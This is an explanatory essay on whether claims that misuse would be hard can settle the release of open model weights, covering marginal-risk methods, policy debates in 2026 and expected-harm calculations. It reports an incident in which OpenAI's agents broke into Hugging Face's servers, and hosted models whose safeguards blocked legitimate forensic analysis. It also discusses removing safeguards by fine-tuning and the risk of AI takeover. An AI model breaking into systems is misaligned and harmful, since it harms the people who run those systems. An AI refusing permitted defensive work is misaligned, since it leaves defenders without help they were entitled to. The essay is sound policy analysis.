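# Whether claims that misuse is hard can settle the release or withholding of AI model weights

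## What developers mean when they say misuse would be hard

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses billions or even trillions of them to calculate its reply to a user's text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and also change it. A developer can publish them for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release, or withhold them. Developers who publish often answer worries about weapons or cyberattacks by saying that using the model to cause serious harm would be too difficult. They are sometimes right, and the dispute is over how much that should count in deciding whether to release the weights.

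Many developers who withhold their models' weights still sell hosted access. They run the model on their own servers, and customers reach it through an app or through an API, an interface for other software. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the options on a scale. The scale runs from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat apps and APIs, to models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. It ends with models whose developers also publish the training data and code and set no limits on use. Most AI models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the data and training code.

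People who have a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new data. A group with little money can take a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and adapt it to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Someone can also use fine-tuning to make a model better at a harmful task or to remove its safeguards.

### What a developer gives up

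Developers build some safeguards into the weights, by training the model to decline harmful requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Other safeguards surround the model, such as filters on requests and replies, account monitoring, identity checks and bans. These external safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says they are trivial to disable for a user who has the weights.

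With hosted access, a developer who discovers abuse can act on it. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. After an open-weight release, the developer has no accounts to ban, cannot see who is running the model, cannot trace a harmful use back to a copy, and cannot make anyone install a fix. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual users, but removal doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Release is therefore irreversible, whereas a company that withholds weights can still publish them later.

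The contrast with hosted models is imperfect. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that customers can override the safeguards of some hosted models through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. Thieves could also steal weights that a developer meant to withhold, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

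### Why the question became urgent in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It opened hosted access the same day and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On the Kimi blog, it conceded that K3 trailed the strongest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claimed that it beat the others it had tested. Four days later, news broke that US officials had explored measures that would effectively ban Chinese models, including sanctions and legal liability for American companies that host them, according to an Axios report relayed in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Misuse was only part of the complaint, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model by training on its outputs, according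 to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). On 24 July Nvidia and 24 other companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that opposed a ban but conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released. More than 70 companies eventually signed. Anthropic did not, and its chief executive published a dissent. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). By August the administration had backed off for the time being, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

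### Five claims under one phrase

"Misuse would be hard" can express at least five different claims. Each requires different evidence, and refuting one does not refute the others.

The plainest claim is that the model lacks the skill. OpenAI made this capability claim in August 2025 for its open-weight release gpt-oss. In worst-case testing, the company deliberately trained the model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks, and it reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. One good demonstration that someone can reach the dangerous level by fine-tuning the weights and adding tools would refute a claim of this kind. The claim would fail even if the model as published fell short of that level, because, as Tse and colleagues argue, developers should assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights. Confirming the claim is much harder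 than refuting it. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Mila institute in Montreal, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes his remark. A capability claim also has to name its field. Kimi K3 scored close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks, but an independent British test put its cyber skills far behind theirs, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

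A developer can grant that the model has real skill and still hold that a plan to misuse it would fail at some other step. The step that most limits a plan's chance of success is its bottleneck, and text may not help much with it. Examples are obtaining a restricted material and doing laboratory work that depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and convey poorly in writing. Meta's safety policy of April 2026 reflects this reasoning. In the passages that Zhang quotes, the company undertakes to weigh an attacker's access to "restricted materials, or lab facilities" along with money and computing power, but it does not say there that these factors suffice. To refute a bottleneck claim, one would have to see people of the relevant kind get past the supposed bottleneck clearly more often with the model's help than similar people do without it, or find a route that avoids the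 step. Even a model that is weak at everything else could get people past the bottleneck if it supplied the one skill they lacked.

Developers also make a safeguard claim, that the measures inside the weights are hard to remove. Researchers call this property tamper resistance. The best current example comes from filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which this resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* states that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make the work onerous. A safeguard claim is therefore a claim about how much removal would cost, even when the developer gives no figure, and it is refuted if someone removes the safeguards for a sum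 that the actors of concern can afford. *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the available techniques as immature.

A claim of low marginal risk means that a release adds little to the risk already posed by existing models, books and the internet. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, reason that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. This differs from a claim that misuse is hard, because it could be true of a harm that is already easy to cause. Evidence of uplift, meaning that people do better at the harmful task with the model than with the tools they had before, would refute it. The result depends on which earlier tools are used for comparison. A closed model whose developer watches for abuse and bans offenders is less available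 to a criminal than a downloadable one, so a developer who compares a release with closed models may understate the risk it adds. Bengio and colleagues also note that if each release takes the previous one as its baseline, every increase in risk can look negligible while the total grows.

Finally, attackers may lack the hardware or the money. Tse and colleagues make this cost claim about the largest open-weight models, which take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that, in their view, the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. K3, for example, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, and running it at a useful speed requires one or more machines with enough fast memory to hold most of that, far more than an ordinary home computer has. But the claim would be false if misuse cost little enough, and attackers need not buy the machines, since they can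 run downloaded weights on rented cloud servers. If a richer group fine-tunes the model and publishes the result, other attackers pay only to run it.

### Hard for whom

The claim that misuse would be "hard" has no definite meaning and can't be tested until someone specifies who would be attempting it. A task that defeats a novice may take a trained scientist a week. A criminal group may be able to hire that scientist, and a state may already employ many.

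Developers vary in how specifically they describe the attackers they have in mind. Zhang collected the descriptions in twelve developers' published safety policies, as they stood in April 2026, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The coding company Magic was the most specific, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. For weapons, Amazon described "a non-subject matter expert". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker in either field. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions, which is a problem because these companies have no controls left after release.

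Developers could be more precise about who would find misuse hard. In work on protecting weights from theft, the research organisation RAND sorted attackers into five tiers, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions. The second tier is a single person proficient in information security with a few weeks, personal equipment and a budget of up to $10,000. RAND did not design this scale for misuse in general, and skill at breaking into computers does not indicate skill in a laboratory. Still, an experiment could contradict the claim that misuse would be hard for one proficient person with a few weeks and $10,000.

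The strongest attackers may not matter most. A state weapons programme with its own experts may gain little from a downloaded model. According to Zhang's extracts from its policy, Google DeepMind expects the greatest uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to go to actors with low to medium resources. There are also far more people in this group, though most will never attempt misuse.

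Tse and colleagues divide potential users of open weights into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and note that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Once one capable group has done this, it no longer matters how hard ordinary users would find it to remove the safeguards themselves. Laboratory skill cannot be shared this way, because each would-be attacker has to acquire it or recruit someone who has it. The need for that skill can therefore still stop novices even after experts have acquired it.

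### The argument in four premises

Assembled in its most defensible form, the case for release on grounds of difficulty runs like this:

1. Serious harm needs several steps.
2. Even with the model, at least one necessary step stays hard.
3. It will stay hard, for the people who matter, for as long as the weights circulate.
4. The benefits of release exceed the remaining expected harm.

So release is acceptable and withholding is unjustified.

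Premise 1 is fairly safe. Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, a standard description of how intrusions proceed, has seven stages, and a biological attack has to get through physical work as well as planning. What gives the number of steps its force is multiplication. If $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ are an attacker's chances at each step, given success at the steps before, the whole plan succeeds with probability

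$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n,$$

and $P$ can never exceed the smallest of them. Take invented chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The plan works about 0.8% of the time. A model that made the first two steps certain would raise this only to 1%. A model that lifted the last step from 0.01 to 0.1 would raise it to about 8%, ten times the original figure. Premise 2 is attractive for exactly this reason, since one stubborn step protects against any amount of help elsewhere. It is also fragile for the same reason: an error about that one step is an error about everything.

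The capability and bottleneck claims, if true, support premise 2 directly. The safeguard and cost claims support it for some actors, by preventing them from obtaining a working harmful version of the model. The claim about marginal risk does not support premise 2 and belongs under premise 4.

Irreversibility weakens premise 3. A company that sells hosted access needs misuse to stay hard only until it next reviews its safeguards, whereas a company that publishes weights needs it to stay hard for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The weights in that copy stay the same, but the price of computing, the tools around the model and the skill of its users change. Evidence that misuse is hard at release therefore supports premise 2 but does not settle premise 3.

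Premise 4 depends on how much expected harm a release adds, which cannot be worked out from the difficulty of misuse alone. For each kind of actor, the added harm is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the rise in the chance of success, plus the harm from any attempts that the release itself prompts. If the damage would be vast, the total can be unacceptable even when misuse is hard. The total can also be tolerable when misuse is easy. Criminals already use AI to write scams, as Bengio and colleagues document, but that alone does not show that publishing a model able to write a convincing email does more harm than good. Some of the benefits of release are also defensive. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had mistaken its reverse engineering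 for an attack, CBS News reported. Refuting a claim that misuse is hard therefore removes one argument for release but is not a sufficient reason to withhold the weights. Even for models not capable enough to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues write only that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

If all four premises hold, a developer may publish the weights. At most, the premises also show that fear of misuse is a poor reason to keep them private. They do not show that withholding the weights is wrong, since companies also do so for commercial reasons that have nothing to do with misuse. Anyone who claims that withholding is wrong has to show what other people lose when the weights stay private.

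## The case for releasing weights when misuse is hard

Supporters of open release make two arguments, and only the first depends on misuse being hard. The first is that a release adds little danger, because the model gives attackers something they already have or don't much need. The second is that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the harm, even if the harm is easy to cause.

### Information is rarely the bottleneck

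The most obvious thing a language model supplies is information, but a lack of information rarely stops an attack. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. They cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model was not significantly better than web search for finding the information a biological attack requires. Those studies used models far less capable than today's, so they are weak evidence now.

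Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that someone with perfect information about how to carry out an attack would still face the bottlenecks of materials, equipment and tacit knowledge. If most attackers fail at those steps, a model that explains the theory more clearly would help them little.

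The obvious reply is that a capable model can teach people to use information as well as supply it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with parts of the July 2026 open letter on these grounds, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. He argued that increasingly capable open models could help people exploit public information to develop biological weapons. If he is right, the fact that the information is already public is not reassuring, because attackers lacked the ability to use it. Experiments with people are needed to measure how much of that ability a model can supply.

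### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to replace general arguments about whether open models are dangerous with an estimate of marginal risk. They adapted threat modelling from computer security into a six-step method. One of the cases they worked through was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For vulnerability detection, the attackers range from individual hackers and small groups to teams with state backing.
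2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. They also had a standing advantage, since an attacker needs one usable flaw and a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own code first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything.
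4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. They also doubted that the companies behind closed models could reliably spot this kind of misuse, because a search for flaws looks much the same whoever is doing it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access than attackers to the systems they are protecting.
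6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this field was low as of February 2024. Their method has no built-in bias towards release, since they also used it to judge the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people altered without their consent. People had already used open image models to make vast numbers of these images, and once someone had fine-tuned a model to depict a particular person, non-experts could use it on a phone or laptop.

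The low rating for vulnerability detection is now out of date. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding vulnerabilities and strictly limited its release. Mythos is a closed model, and Kimi K3 lagged far behind the best closed models in cyber skill, but the last assumption in step six no longer looks safe. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that attackers' use of AI might again upset the balance. Anyone who cites the 2024 rating today has to redo at least steps four to six.

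Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that existing research could not establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, which leaves the risk unknown rather than low. Whether an unknown risk should favour publishing or withholding depends on who bears the burden of proof, and the six steps include no rule for assigning it. The researchers acknowledge that their framework is not a complete method for deciding on a release. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

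The best objection to reasoning from marginal risk is that the answer depends on the baseline, which the analyst chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of group would succeed in an attack 1% of the time using only web search, 3% using hosted models with their safeguards, 4% using the open models already in circulation, and 5% using a new open model. The new release adds four, two or one percentage points, depending on which of the first three cases is the baseline. All three figures are correct, so a developer can quote whichever suits it.

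A developer deciding whether to publish one model's weights should use as its baseline the world in which it doesn't publish them. In that world, attackers still have the web, every open model already published, and whatever they can extract from hosted models, whose safeguards sometimes fail. In the example, this baseline gives an answer of one point. It also lets small additions accumulate unnoticed, as Bengio and colleagues warned. The comparison depends on a forecast, because the release adds very little if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, but may add a great deal if the model is well ahead of everything else that people can download.

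### Defences outside the model

If the hard steps lie outside the model, the defences arguably belong there too. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They point out that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. In their example, an attacker who wants to defraud a company's employee by email scans social media for personal details, picks a target and has a model write a persuasive message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the model has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Training the model to refuse will therefore either block a lot of legitimate work or fail to stop the attacker.

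Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences "downstream", at the points where an attacker has to act on the world. Against fraudulent email, that means filters, safer browsers and operating systems, and training for staff. Against biological weapons, it means screening purchases of the necessary materials. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, or if the attacker used none. They accept that training a model to refuse makes misuse somewhat harder for casual attackers. But if such training was never the main barrier, a developer who publishes weights is giving up a weak defence.

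This argument understates what the developer gives up by releasing weights, because it considers only a model judging a request. A company that hosts a model can also look at everything an account has done over several weeks, which supplies some of the context the model lacks in a single conversation. The company still can't see the attacker's other tools.

Defences are also weaker than they should be. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and they call the US government's record on building resilience underwhelming. They blame slow policymaking, and they may well be right that improving it would do more good than controls on models. But a purchasing check, for example, can't prevent misuse until someone introduces it. A developer who relies on downstream defences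 to justify a release therefore needs to show that they exist.

### Where US policy stands

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, considered marginal risk in a July 2024 report on the benefits and risks of open models, which President Biden had ordered in 2023. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

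The Trump administration favours open weights more strongly, and for different reasons. In August 2026 it told AI companies that its new programme of voluntary government testing would not cover open-weight models. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exclusion would hold "at least for now". On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models. The administration says they give startups dependable and cheaper alternatives to proprietary systems. Members of Congress also cite competition with China. Neither reason concerns whether misuse is hard. The exclusion also makes that question harder to answer, because the government gives up a chance to test these models before anyone can download them.

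Chinese models are a partial exception to this support. The administration is considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of them, and two Republican committee chairs want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Software companies are still lobbying, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to protect access to open weights (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues judge that the direction of AI policy under them is still unclear (*November 2026 US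 Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Defenders need models too

Nvidia and its co-signatories based their July 2026 case for open weights on the benefits, without claiming that misuse was hard. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They added that closed models are not safe by default, since intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The list of co-signatories later grew to more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and most of the big technology companies on it have business interests in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

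The letter gives a government reasons not to ban open weights in general, but a developer could accept all of them and still decide that a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

The best example for the defenders' argument came from one of the signatories, the hosting company Hugging Face. Days before the letter appeared, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how staff had investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. The staff wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This required submitting large volumes of genuine attack commands, and safeguards on the hosted models they tried first blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) later reported that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

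The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, so the stolen credentials and the attackers' data never left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The episode counts against the view that withholding weights keeps people safe, because the attack came from a closed developer's models and the defenders could not get enough help from another closed developer's models.

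It is still one incident, and it supports a narrower conclusion than the letter's. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Closed developers could meet part of that need by giving trusted security teams versions with fewer restrictions, although the teams would then have to send data outside their own systems. GLM-5.2 was also behind the best closed models. US government evaluators judged it comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Because a model that people could already download was good enough, the incident shows that having open models is valuable, but it provides little evidence about the value of publishing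 a stronger one.

Kapoor and Narayanan note that fuzzers and similar software security tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and have been free for anyone to download. Defenders had the same tools and deeper access to the systems they were testing, so the tools became a core part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same to happen with language models if defenders invest in using them.

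The best objection is that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. After a release, attackers and defenders can find the same flaw on the same day. An attacker can use it as soon as the attack works, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. Defenders gain from the release where they can do all this before attackers act. A browser maker that updates its users' machines automatically often can, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff often can't, and a model that finds more flaws leaves the hospital worse off until somebody replaces the equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful for this reason. When malicious software first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down leading e-commerce sites. The claim that defenders gain is therefore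 true only of some systems, and a release also gives the model to people attacking the others.

### Spreading power

Hosted access lets a few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, control who may use the most capable models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release, The National Law Review reports. The order, an unpublished letter, required an export licence before any foreign person could use them. Two weeks later a second letter exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but in July Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions. For about three weeks, most of the world could not use either model, and a foreign company that had built a product on Fable had no way to restore its access.

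Nobody can switch off downloaded weights by letter. The irreversibility that worries opponents of release is exactly what protects the user here.

Kapoor and colleagues describe a less obvious form of the same problem. The developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable use for everyone who depends on it, and when many products run on one model, they can all fail together. Open weights let other people make different choices and build on different versions. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that resisting the abuse of AI often requires making powerful models more widely available, because concentrated power is itself one of the main dangers. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle applies to governments, so it does not oblige a company to publish its weights.

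It is less clear how much open weights spread power. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights do much to reduce concentration in computing and specialised hardware, which the largest open models need. The most popular open models come from a handful of Chinese companies, which can stop publishing new ones at any time, though they can't take back the weights people already have.

A more serious difficulty is that a release gives power to everyone, including people who will abuse it. Supporters are in effect choosing many small abuses over the possibility of one overwhelming abuse by a company or a state. That choice is reasonable when a small group can do only limited damage, as with fraud, but much less so when a small group could start a pandemic. Supporters then have to argue either that misuse is hard or that release has some benefit large enough to compare with the deaths.

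### Outside research, and a price in lives

Safety research might be such a benefit. Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internals, retrain it and study it without the developer's filters. They can also repeat an experiment years later, which they can't do with a hosted model that the company has retired. Kapoor and colleagues consider the weights essential to several kinds of safety and security research, but note that other kinds also need the training data, which developers rarely publish.

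In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, extended this argument to open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, so he was not relying on misuse being hard. He estimated that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. He took COVID-19 to have killed about 30 million people and thought the releases would raise the chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year.

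These figures are only roughly consistent. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require either a chance of about 0.33% or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt said that the estimate was very uncertain and depended heavily on the number of bioterrorists who are even slightly competent.

He then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To cover that, open release would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than selling hosted access to the same model would, and he doubted that it could. Although he thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh the harms, on his figures lower prices and more competition would not justify a release at this level of capability.

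The deciding factor for Greenblatt was the risk that AI systems escape human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and the expected share of humanity that AI would kill, by takeover or otherwise, at perhaps 20%. With about eight billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release would offset the 100,000 deaths it caused if it reduced that larger toll by one part in 16,000. He thought it probably would, by helping researchers outside the AI companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

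With stakes that large, a tiny effect in the opposite direction would reverse the answer. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thought was probably bad. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000 on the chance of a takeover, or be confident of its direction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all calculations of this kind because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to derive the probabilities. They and Greenblatt both see value in open models, but it is hard to accept both their reasons and his.

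One critic challenged the estimate of the benefit more directly, saying that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which reach dangerous levels of skill later. Greenblatt himself thought that release would be substantially less beneficial if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

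He did not campaign for release, either. He thought it would be aggressive for a company to publish such a model on its own authority. He wanted developers to at least filter virology out of the training data and press for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. He also expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help.

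## The case for withholding weights even if misuse is hard today

Someone can accept that misuse of a model is hard today and still oppose publishing its weights. They would be rejecting the third premise of the case for release, that misuse will stay hard for as long as the weights circulate. A claim that misuse is hard covers only what people can do with the model using current tools and skills.

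India's chief economic adviser, writing in a personal capacity in the newspaper Mint, gave a reason to expect misuse to get easier. The adviser agreed with supporters of release that information had never been the bottleneck, but argued that a capable AI model can help a novice work out why a step failed and can stand in for a missing mentor. This reduces the need for training and tacit skill, on which many claims that misuse is hard rely. The adviser thought that the physical barriers still held, since a model cannot supply a pathogen or a laboratory, but warned that automated laboratories were weakening them too. The article cites no experiment that measures how fast this is happening, but the case for withholding requires only a real chance that the barriers will fall while the weights are still circulating.

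### What Anthropic wants

In July 2026 Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, because *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that substantially all its revenue comes from its own AI tools. Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models from startups and universities exempt. He wrote that open weights potentially carry a higher risk, but he wanted tests to establish whether a particular model is dangerous.

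Amodei disagreed with the Nvidia letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, using biology as his example. He worried that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. Supporters of release disagree with him about availability, because their bottleneck claim depends on some of the materials or skills being hard to get. Amodei offered no evidence that they are easy to get, and presented the asymmetry between attack and defence as a worry that testing should settle.

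He also didn't say what should happen to a model that failed its tests. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, and took the statement as an invitation to draw the obvious conclusion. Amodei was more explicit on 30 November. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he proposed a legal power to block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This would heavily affect open-weight developers, who lose the safeguards around a model when they publish it.

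Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) discusses the suspicion that the proposals are regulatory capture, meaning that a rich company is seeking rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The law firm judges the exemption for small developers a real answer to this suspicion, but adds that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

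Researchers with no model to sell have reached similar but more conditional conclusions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes sharing more capable models under the right conditions and withholding or restricting them where there are credible threats of misuse. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model that compares hosted access with three forms of open release, one of which gives selected defenders a head start. It charges open releases a one-time cost for harms that persist because nobody can recall the copies. It also separates sophisticated attackers, who can steal or copy a withheld model or find a foreign substitute, from opportunists, who mostly can't. If a group finds substitutes at rate $\lambda$, and the model is worth $u$ to it, then releasing the weights raises the group's expected capability at time $t$ by

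$$u e^{-\lambda t}.$$

For opportunists $\lambda$ is close to zero, so a release gives them nearly all of $u$.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and hosted access did best in 18.3% of them. It did best in 2.5% of the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% of the quarter with the most. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With narrower ranges hosted access did best in 7.7% of cases, and with wider ones in 32.3%. Still, the results support the claim that withholding can be right even when sophisticated attackers have other options, if enough opportunists don't.

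### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the logic of irreversible decisions half a century ago, when they were thinking about land. The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case. An owner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and by the second period the owner will know what each choice is worth. Let $B_0$ be the second-period benefit of preserving the land and $B_1$ the benefit of having developed it. An owner who waits can choose the larger of the two after learning what they are. An owner who decides in advance can choose only the larger average. The first is never worth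 less than the second:

$$E[\max(B_0, B_1)] \ge \max(E[B_0], E[B_1]).$$

The gap between the two sides is called the quasi-option value. Anyone who uses averages and ignores the chance to learn omits this value and so undervalues waiting.

For model weights, suppose that a release brings a benefit $b$ in each of two periods. With probability $q$ the difficulty fails, and a harm $H$ follows. Releasing now is worth $2b - qH$. A developer can instead wait for one period, learn whether the difficulty will fail, and release only if it won't. This is worth $(1-q)b$, because the developer gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the harm. Waiting is better when

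$$qH > b(1+q).$$

In this example, $b = 1$ and $q = 0.05$, so the developer is 95% sure misuse will stay hard. These invented figures show how the choice changes with the size of the harm.

| Harm if the difficulty fails | Release now | Wait, then decide | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

Waiting is better than immediate release when $H$ exceeds 21, and immediate release is better than never releasing when $H$ is below 40. Between 21 and 40, a developer who considers only "release" and "never release" will release the weights, even though waiting would be better. The claim that misuse is hard today is 95% likely to be true in every row of the table, so its truth can't settle whether to release the weights now.

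The calculation assumes that waiting one period reveals the truth for certain. It also assumes that the harm comes only after that period, can't be undone, and has a size the developer can estimate. Finally, it assumes that the developer cares about the average outcome, and that $b$ counts only what downloadable weights provide beyond hosted access, which the developer can sell in the meantime.

The calculation also assumes that the benefit is the same in both periods, which favors waiting because AI models go out of date quickly. If the benefit is 1.5 in the first period and 0.5 in the second, waiting is better only when $H$ exceeds 30.5. If the model will be worthless by the second period, waiting is the same as never releasing it.

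### When a rival may publish anyway

A developer's restraint achieves less if somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Let $r$ be the probability that, where the difficulty fails, a rival's release causes the same harm anyway. Releasing now is still worth $2b - qH$, but waiting is now worth $(1-q)b - rqH$. The condition for waiting becomes

$$(1-r)qH > b(1+q).$$

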